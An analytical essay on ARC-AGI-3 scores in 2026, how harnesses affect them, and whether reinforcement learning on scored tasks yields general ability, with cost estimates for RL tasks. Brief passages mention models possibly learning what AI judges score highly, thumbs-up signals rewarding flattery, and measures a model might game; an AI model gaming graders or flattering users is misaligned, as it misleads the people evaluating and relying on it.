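Scores rose quickly from July. The table shows results on the semi-private games, with a separate column for each harness (the software that feeds a model its observations and keeps its memory). The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every model. The provider's harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
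| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, although there was time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. Most of the November figures come from Faisal's article, but the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. Faisal gives 81.2% as the highest score any model has reached on the standard harness, so neither the 97.7% nor the 99.09% listed for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon can have come from it.

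GPT-6 Astra must have finished every game to score 99.9%. A model that missed only the last level of one five-level game would lose a third of that game's points, and its average over the 55 games could be at most 99.4%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that in one run with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result is less impressive than it looks because only moves count. Astra could think for any length of time before each move, whereas a person may find it quicker to make a move and see what happens. The human participants also earned their bonus for finishing a game, regardless of how many moves they used.

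Astra's notes suggest that it had figured out how the games worked. It wrote down rules, positions and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In the example with the container of paint, Opus 4.7 had not figured out how the game worked.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI looked into the harness in July because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not small puzzle games. It found two causes. After every move, the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record can hold about 42 screens. A single hard level can take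 people 50 moves, which is more than that record could hold at one screen per move.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long, a step known as compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported the combined effect of the two changes, so their individual effects can't be separated. The 38.3% doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

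According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons fair. Part of the dispute was over whether it had tested OpenAI's models through an outdated interface. Since September, the foundation has published both kinds of result. It still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which leaves the model to decide what to write down for later.

Letting a model keep its reasoning doesn't seem to count as help with the game. Neither harness gives the model any information about the rules, and human players also remember their recent thoughts. Zero-shot transfer, when measured on the first rollout, also allows the model to learn during that rollout. The score with OpenAI's harness is therefore the better measure of whether a model can master a new game, since the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes. Astra was surprisingly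 uneven at taking notes. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting, while with OpenAI's harness it never scored below 96.7%.

Comparisons between models should use scores from the same column. Much of the coverage of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's coverage did too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

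Some harnesses do help models. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. In one game it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score stayed at 0%. Another harness let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation credits those results to the model and its software together.

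### Equal on the old puzzles, far apart on the new games

The still puzzles turn out to be a poor guide to how a model will do in the games. These are the scores in the foundation's results table:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
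| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, are level on ARC-AGI-1 and about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. In the games, Sonnet scored 72.44%, 28 times Inkling's score. The table doesn't list the harness for either model. Sonnet probably used its provider's harness, since that score on the standard one would put it ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, and if Inkling used the standard harness, the different harnesses explain part of the gap.

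The difference in harness is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between Astra and Inkling. Astra's largest gain from a change of harness was from 17.5% to 98.0%, at low effort. The same proportional gain would raise Inkling's score to only about 14%.

One explanation is that Inkling's skill at the still puzzles comes mostly from practice on similar puzzles, and so is coverage. But the games also require a model to explore, keep track of a long record and revise its conclusions, and the still puzzles test none of these skills. A model could have learned a fully general way to find rules in grids and still lack them. The comparison shows that a high score on one kind of new puzzle doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when the same foundation designed both around the same basic concepts.

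### Did the developers train on similar games?

The foundation's rule against specially prepared systems is hard to enforce when developers don't publish their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about the training behind their models' results. In a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that its harness changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". That statement covers the two memory settings, not the games or other environments in Astra's training. Anthropic had not explained the improvement in Opus 5 when The Decoder reported on it, and the magazine thought specially prepared data and RL were plausible causes. System cards, in which laboratories describe how they tested a model, can also lack detail. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details about the evaluation" behind Astra's hallucination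 score.

Agents built for a particular kind of game can score highly on a much smaller budget than a leading laboratory's. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran offline on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. It used an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside an agent that tests its guesses with short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, although one of the selected entries used weights with extra RL training. The winning entry in the final ranking, from another team, scored 72.56%. Because these systems were built for this kind of game, their scores are little evidence of what an unprepared model can do.

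The 55 semi-private games could also have leaked, because commercial models have been playing the same ones since March. There is no evidence of a leak, but the contest results can't rule one out for commercial models, which don't take part in the contest.

If Astra trained on lookalike games, its results would be weaker evidence of general intelligence, but this would count much less against premise 3. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of invented puzzle games and it then finished 55 unfamiliar ones, it did what the proposer hoped a system would do with game 101, and the forum sceptic now has an example. This would be near transfer, though further than XLand's, because the rules and goals differ from game to game. If OpenAI used no such games, the transfer was further still and more impressive. Either way, nobody outside the company can calculate a transfer ratio, because that requires scores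 from before and after a known course of training.

### A commercial game newer than the model

Games released after a model's training data ends offer a partial check, since no AI developer designed them as a test. OpenAI points to a run posted by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Sol itself operated the game, working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

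The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is one successful run with no count of failures and no human score for comparison. The game is also a sequel, and players have written at length about the original's strategy, so Sol could have learned most of what it needed from that writing. SIMA 2 had a similar advantage in the survival game ASKA after training on Valheim. ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than either of these, but they resemble existing games far less.

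### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of Astra's score. The foundation that launched the benchmark called the result only "meaningful progress towards generalization", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call it AGI. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard in response to Astra's result.

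The ARC Prize Foundation considers its games narrow. They share one format and a few controls, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and most work is messier than these games. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

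The fixed goals matter most for premise 4. A program can tell whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, so a model can finish all 55 games without doing any work that a program can't score, which is the kind of work the proposal most needs skills to transfer to.

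## Broad coverage or general ability: the dispute

Premise 4 is that training on scored tasks improves performance on very different kinds of work. Puzzle games with fixed goals can't settle whether this is true, so both sides of the dispute argue from other evidence, mainly what laboratories pay for and how people learn.

### Why laboratories still build practice environments

One argument against premise 4 comes from Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It concerns the environments that laboratories buy to teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel, and it goes roughly like this:

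1. People can learn a job without first rehearsing every program it involves.
2. If models will soon learn on the job the way people do, these environments are pointless.
3. If models won't, AGI is not close.
4. Laboratories keep building the environments, so they apparently expect models to go on generalising poorly.

Patel illustrates the first step with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the reply misses why employers value people, who can pick up such tasks from an explanation or from experience. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's macrophages and each small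 task that followed.

The second step is the weakest. Even a company that expected its models to learn on the job next year might pay to train them on browser use now, because it has a product to sell this year. Teaching a skill once and copying it is also cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

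A stronger reply is that practice on many programs may itself produce the general skill. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) describes this as the laboratories' main bet. After millions of tasks in thousands of environments, a model should have learned to keep working on an unfamiliar problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then learn a new job within a single session, by reading and trying things out, without any change to its weights. If an employee takes six months to become useful, the model would need enough memory to hold the equivalent of those six months. On this view, the second step of Patel's argument fails because a model learns how to learn by training in the environments.

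Patel calls this an open empirical question. His main evidence against the bet is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may do worse on texts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of the text, not kinds of work. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, and they favour the bet, because the best models now learn small unfamiliar games within one session.

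The first step is also open to challenge. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic pointed out that someone who had never used Photoshop would struggle to edit a photo and would look for a video of someone doing it. But one video is far less practice than a model gets. Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas conceded in the same interview that there was no evidence that anyone could teach models as fast as they could teach people.

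Laboratories were still buying environments for narrow skills a year after Patel's argument. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how data companies divide the economy into ever smaller specialities, some as narrow as cross-border company buyouts, and hire an expert in each to design the tasks and scoring. That looks much more like buying coverage than relying on transfer, although a laboratory that wanted breadth for its own sake might buy the same things.

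### What changed Patel's mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected general AI much sooner. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026 a model solved in 88 hours a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI research suits this kind of ability even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter,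 and it can measure both. He also cites METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

In December 2025 Patel had rejected this route to AGI. Its supporters said that training on scored tasks only had to produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it would then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. The mathematics results weaken that objection, because models without that ability have now solved other problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

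But he has not accepted premise 4. He still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later. He expects training on scored tasks to produce a narrow AI researcher, whose discoveries would then produce general AI. This is closer to the forum proposer's automated search for better designs than to transfer from 100 games to game 101.

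The route works only if there are good ways to score AI research itself. The critic Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague idea like intelligence into a measure that a model can't game. Patel answered that several such measures exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on and how fast it masters a new video game. He calls quick mastery of new games one of the key differences between people and current AI. That claim was already out of date for small puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it may still be true of large commercial games.

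### The student who drills for contests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that current training methods will ever produce models that generalise as people do. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet had so little effect on the economy. A model might fix a bug and introduce a second, then bring back the first when the user complained about the second. He suspects that laboratories, without quite meaning to, choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. This would do little harm if practice carried over well to other tasks, because a model that got better at the tests would also get better at ordinary work.

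Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

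The comparison is weaker evidence against the proposal than it seems. A student who excels after 100 hours was probably more talented to begin with, so the example doesn't show that the first student's extra 9,900 hours made their ability narrower. The first student also drilled in only one subject, whereas the proposal relies on breadth. Patel suggested in the interview that developers could either widen the range of environments or find a method by which training in one environment improves performance in others. Sutskever complains that nobody has such a method. Widening the range helps to some extent, as Zeng, Ivison and colleagues found when they increased the number of puzzle environments from one to 256.

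Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than current AI systems do. A defender of current methods could say that people only seem to learn faster because they evolved with useful abilities. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for people to have evolved abilities specific to them.

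Bricken attributed the gap to size. He put the human brain at 30 to 300 trillion connections, compared with about 2 trillion weights in a very large model of 2025, and larger models need fewer examples to learn something. He said he didn't know how to convert connections into weights. If he is right, the gap should close as models grow, with no new method. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, saw little sign of this by June 2026 and thought that recent gains had come more from wider and better data than from learning more from each example.

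Sutskever is mainly concerned with how quickly a system learns, which broad coverage doesn't address. He points out that people know far less than a pretrained model and rely on learning as they go. He wants to build a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, who can't yet do any job but could learn any of them.

### What brain training shows about people

Research on human training complicates the claim that people generalise well. *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen and colleagues, 2010) studied 11,430 people who practised reasoning, memory, planning and attention exercises online for six weeks. They improved at every exercise they practised, but not at untrained tests, even closely related ones. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses. Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but its average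 effect on distant abilities was zero after correction for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The same was true of training in music, video games and chess, so the forum sceptic's reply about chess and the law school exam describes people well.

These results are compatible with Sutskever's view, because learning new things quickly is different from getting better at one thing by practising another. A chess player may learn contract law quickly, but practising chess isn't the reason. People's generality therefore doesn't seem to come from far transfer between practised skills, which suggests that a machine that learned quickly could also be general without such transfer.

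Evidence from schooling is more encouraging. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. A year of school involves far more practice than a brain-training course and covers many more subjects. Some of the gain may still be near transfer, from skills that schools teach and the tests also use.

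The brain-training results probably don't apply to a model whose weights are all being trained. Owen and colleagues asked people to practice for as little as ten minutes three times a week, or about three hours in total, which can't change much in an adult brain that has been learning for decades. An RL run can involve far more training. Douglas argued that the computing power used in training is a decent guide to how much new ability it adds, and that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had gone beyond human knowledge through RL alone.

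A network can also reorganise what its skills have in common. Bricken said that Anthropic's models use the same internal pattern for an idea such as largeness in several languages, and Douglas added that bigger models share more of these patterns between languages. If RL strengthened a pattern that many skills share, all of those skills could benefit.

But training that can change every weight won't necessarily change them usefully. In his essay on learning on the job, Patel describes RL updates as extremely sparse, altering the model only as much as the outcome requires. That protects old skills, but it also puts little pressure on the model to reorganise. Changes that do spread can do damage, as when SIMA 2's exam scores fell after its game training. The human studies are therefore weak evidence against premise 4, and experiments on models should count for more. But those experiments have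 so far found a broadly similar pattern, with much larger gains on related tasks than on distant ones.

### From scored work to unscored work

Zeng and colleagues at Tencent, who mixed mathematics with ordinary conversation, also tested whether a model handles open-ended requests better after practicing them. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight model for 450 steps each. One copy trained only on questions with checkable answers, while the other also trained on open-ended requests, with a second model grading its responses to them.

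| Test | Checkable questions only | With open-ended requests added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 71.5 | 84.8 |

Adding the open-ended requests barely changed performance on the checkable subjects, which supports premise 2, but it raised the Arena-Hard score by 13.3 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training on checkable tasks alone does not transfer effectively to broader work.

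Their numbers don't quite establish that, because they don't include the model's score before training. If it started at 40 on Arena-Hard, training on checkable questions alone would have added 31.5 points, about 70% of the 44.8 that the mixed training added. If it started at 70, checkable questions would have added 1.5 points out of 14.8, or about 10%. The first result would be impressive transfer and the second almost none. Part of the mixed copy's lead may also come from learning what AI judges score highly, because an AI judge scores Arena-Hard and the mixed copy had trained against another one.

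The Tencent team also tested models that other groups had trained only on checkable tasks. On a writing benchmark, one such model with 14 billion weights scored 6.3, compared with 8.5 for the Tencent team's own model of that size and 7.2 for the ordinary chat version of the same base model. Another, trained only on mathematics, scored 1.2, which is so low that it may have been failing to produce a normal piece of writing at all. The mathematics model came from a study by Huan and colleagues, which had found that RL on mathematics helped in a wide range of other fields, but the benefit evidently did not extend to writing.

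DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, offers some evidence that training on reasoning tasks improves other skills. Zeng and colleagues note that it is much better at creative writing than one would expect, given that most of its RL was on reasoning tasks. But its other training could explain the improvement, and they add that R1-Zero, the version trained only on checkable tasks, did not generalise well to everyday requests.

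These results suggest that practice on checkable tasks gives a model useful habits, such as reasoning before it answers, but that the model still needs some practice on open-ended work to use those habits well there. It may not need much, since open-ended requests made up only about a tenth of the Tencent team's training questions. However, the studies measure short answers, and none tests whether a model trained only on scored tasks gets better at something like planning a research programme.

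### What AI mathematics shows about other fields

The mathematics of 2026 seems at first to be strong evidence about research in general. A long proof requires many decisions that nobody scores, such as which approach to try, which results from other fields might help and when to give up. Models evidently make these decisions well enough to settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. So a model can learn a good deal of judgment from a score at the end of a task, and its developer doesn't need to grade every step.

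But the final proof is still checkable, and models have had a great deal of practice at mathematics. Their success there, though remarkable, is therefore mostly coverage, and it doesn't show that the same judgment would appear in a field where attempts never receive a reliable score. In his November essay, Patel accepts that even within mathematics, progress has favoured the parts that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over inventing new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good point about how much they can achieve, but it doesn't support premise 4.

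Douglas had expected this kind of unevenness. In 2025 he told Patel that AI would probably help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more layers that people can verify. Many fields fall between science and fiction in this respect. An economist can check the arithmetic in a forecast immediately and the forecast itself a year later, but may never find out whether the question was worth asking. The mathematics results make rapid progress on the arithmetic very likely, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will improve at choosing questions.

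### If coverage is enough for office work

Douglas and Bricken think this dispute doesn't have to be resolved for most office work to be automated. They argued in the same interview that even if AI methods stopped improving and models never became generally intelligent, companies could collect data on each kind of office task and train models on it. Bricken expected this to automate white-collar work within about five years, because the work is so valuable and the data is easy enough to collect. Douglas told Patel that a model trained in a loop built around Patel's podcast would probably become incredibly good at whatever Patel wanted it to do.

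Patel disagrees about what a job consists of. In his December 2025 essay, he says that workers do a hundred things a day that depend on judgment and local knowledge, and that these things change daily. No fixed set of skills, however large, could therefore automate even one job.

His macrophage example shows how the two positions might be reconciled. A developer who trained a model on slides from one laboratory might have to start again for the next. After training on slides from hundreds of laboratories, the model would probably need few or no labelled examples to handle a new one, much as the Procgen agents handled new levels after practising on enough others. This is near transfer, which the evidence supports fairly well. A model that covered the common tasks and adapted to local variations through near transfer could handle much of the work in accounting or customer support without far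 transfer.

Learning on the job could extend this further. In June 2026, Patel imagined an AI that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains the underlying model to make the same predictions without the week's notes that it made with them, so that what it learned goes into its weights. The model gets better at work close to what it already knew, and the next round starts from there. Repeated rounds might take it far from the scored tasks it was first trained on. But Douglas warned that a thumbs up can be a terrible signal to train on, because people also approve of answers that flatter them.

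Some office work would remain out of reach of this process for a long time. Patel's examples include building a business and winning court cases, which nobody can reset and replay like a practice environment. People who do such work well usually have only a few attempts to learn from. The difference between coverage and general ability matters in practice for these jobs because developers can't collect enough attempts to train on.

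## What it costs to train on one more task

Where skills don't transfer, developers have to pay for each one separately, so the cost in premise 5 depends on the price of adding one task. That price includes the labour of creating the task and the compute the model uses to practise it.

### The computing

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule of thumb that a model with N active weights needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on one. RL does both with every token of a rollout, for a total of about 8N per token. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each rollout to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the copy, which raises the total to about 10N.

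If a model with 100 billion active weights makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, it generates 32 million tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a chip does 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour, the task takes about 26 chip-hours and costs about $51. The true figure would be higher, because chips sit idle while a test runs or a page loads, and because generating tokens one after another uses the hardware less efficiently than pretraining does.

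The figures of 64 attempts and 500,000 tokens per attempt come from an example in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which prices the tokens differently. It uses the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for the output of its flagship model, Grok 4, because a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell tokens made with them. At that price, the 32 million tokens cost $480. Developers usually reuse a task in several training runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

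The 500,000-token figure was a forecast for 2026. In August 2025, rollouts on the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year.

The example's cost in December 2026, 16 months later, depends on which model the developer trains. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If that pace has continued, training a model about as capable as Grok 4 on the task could now cost between $22 and $56 per run. But laboratories want to train their newest model. If tokens from flagship models still sell for $15 per million and rollouts have kept growing at the same rate, the average rollout is now about 855,000 tokens long and a run costs about $820.

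| Assumptions | One run of 64 rollouts | Five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 rollouts of 100,000 tokens at $15 per million | $96 | $480 |
| Forecast rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $480 | $2,400 |
| The forecast example on a model of 2025 ability, at December 2026 cost | $22–56 | $110–280 |
| Rollouts of 855,000 tokens in December 2026, still at $15 per million | $820 | $4,100 |

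Others thought $2,400 was too high even in 2025. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) guessed that a long rollout costs between $0.10 and $1 and that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A commenter pointed out that the two sides roughly agree on the number of rollouts, since the example from Erdil and colleagues uses 64 in each of five runs, or 320 in total. They differ on the price per rollout, which is $7.50 in that example. ryan_greenblatt replied that many training tasks are short and that customers can easily pay three times what the computing costs.

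Removing the markup alone would cut the $480 to $160. The right price depends on whether the company could have sold the tokens it used for training. If demand exceeds what its chips can supply, training costs it the full sale price.

### Making the task

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive rights made a deal four to five times more expensive.

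The environment may cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack, the office messaging program. A replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the website replica adds about $100 per task and the Slack replica about $1,500. Coding environments are cheaper to set up but often hold only one task.

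Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should spend about as much on making a task as on the computing to practise it. If the computing costs $2,400, a $100 task with a poor grader would waste most of the money. Conversely, if the computing costs only $100, a $2,000 task is hard to justify unless many training runs can use it. Erdil and colleagues sell such tasks, but their argument is still sensible. In the exchange with the commenter, ryan_greenblatt expected spending on environments to be closer to a tenth of spending on RL compute, because a company can order more chips much faster than it can organise more people to write good tasks.

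Some tasks can be extracted from work people have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 changes to public software. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the project kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, slightly under 5% of the changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. The method works because programmers write tests for their work, which people in few other occupations do.

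Models can also write the tasks. In experiments with a model of 8 billion weights, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured costs of 15 to 21 cents for a machine-made task and about $4 for a machine-made environment. These costs are thousands of times lower than the prices Barber and Denain heard, but the tasks and environments are much simpler. Machine-made data also stops helping if there is too much of it. Success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone once there were about nine artificial environments for each real one. The same drop came at about three to one for tasks and less than two to one for recorded attempts. He, Chen and colleagues suggest that environments can be added in the highest proportion because they are running programs, so an interpreter checks them at every step.

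### New environments, new tasks or more attempts

Given a fixed budget, a developer can build more environments, write more tasks or let the model make more attempts at the tasks it has. He and colleagues varied each of these separately and fitted the results to a curve:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here L is −ln of the success rate on held-out tests, D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant, and L∞ is the part of L that increasing D can't remove. For the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and code, the exponent α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the reducible part of L, while doubling tasks removed 16% and doubling attempts removed 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject tested.

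Most of the benefit from new environments came from those that differed substantially. One test kept the number of coding environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one software project with eight variants each of eight projects. The success rate on projects the model had never trained on rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Changing only the content, with the same tools and rules, helped very little.

This supports premise 3 but is less favorable to premise 5, since a different environment is usually the most expensive of the three to buy. He and colleagues estimate that new software projects were the best use of money only up to about $40 each, and concede that one with working tests plausibly costs more. But their training runs were tiny by commercial standards, and a laboratory whose computing bill is millions of times larger could reasonably pay far more for an environment.

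### One bit per attempt

RL also seems a wasteful way to use compute, because a long attempt may give the model only a pass or fail result. Toby Ord quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 carries about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of this, so each token provides only about 3 new bits.

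A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only when the model passes half the time. For a pass rate of p, the information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 2%, near the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, each attempt provides only about 0.14 bits. The 64 attempts in the $480 example use 32 million tokens and provide at most 64 bits, one per attempt. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide about 96 million bits, or 1.5 million times as much.

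Ord calls these figures upper limits. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than 1 bit. Bits also differ in value. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the exact wording of a stranger's hasty comment, which matters less to a programmer than whether a bug fix worked. The comparison explains why RL can't teach a model French from scratch, but it is little help in estimating how much compute it takes to make a model better at using French it already knows. A few bits may be enough to choose between methods that the model learned in pretraining.

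Ord also suspects that the shortage of information will make models less general. Pretraining on Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter stories gave models abilities nobody had planned, whereas RL deepens the skills developers choose to train. If he is right, developers would have to buy more tasks to cover the same range of work. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is some evidence against his suspicion, unless the models had been trained on many similar games.

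### Ten thousand times more compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates what extra RL achieves in practice. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME, a school mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more RL, and the other the effect of letting the finished model think for longer. Each covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. More thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

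A tenfold increase in compute therefore raised the score by about 30 points when used for thinking and about 15 when used for RL. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more thinking compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. A later graph for OpenAI's o3 fits this fairly well, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and Ord estimates that matching one such step would take about a million times more RL compute.

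Early increases in RL still added little to total compute, because RL started from so little. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, or about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point and had perhaps one or two jumps left that would add little to the total.

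Epoch AI replied that the estimate is based on little data, since it relies on slopes read from a few points on graphs without absolute numbers. Better training methods can also change the slope, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the training cost.

The estimate depends heavily on that slope. If a better method doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, the 10,000 would shrink to 100 and the million to 1,000. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which one method's slope was more than twice another's, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

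The cost of long thinking is also falling. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while one from December 2025 used about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

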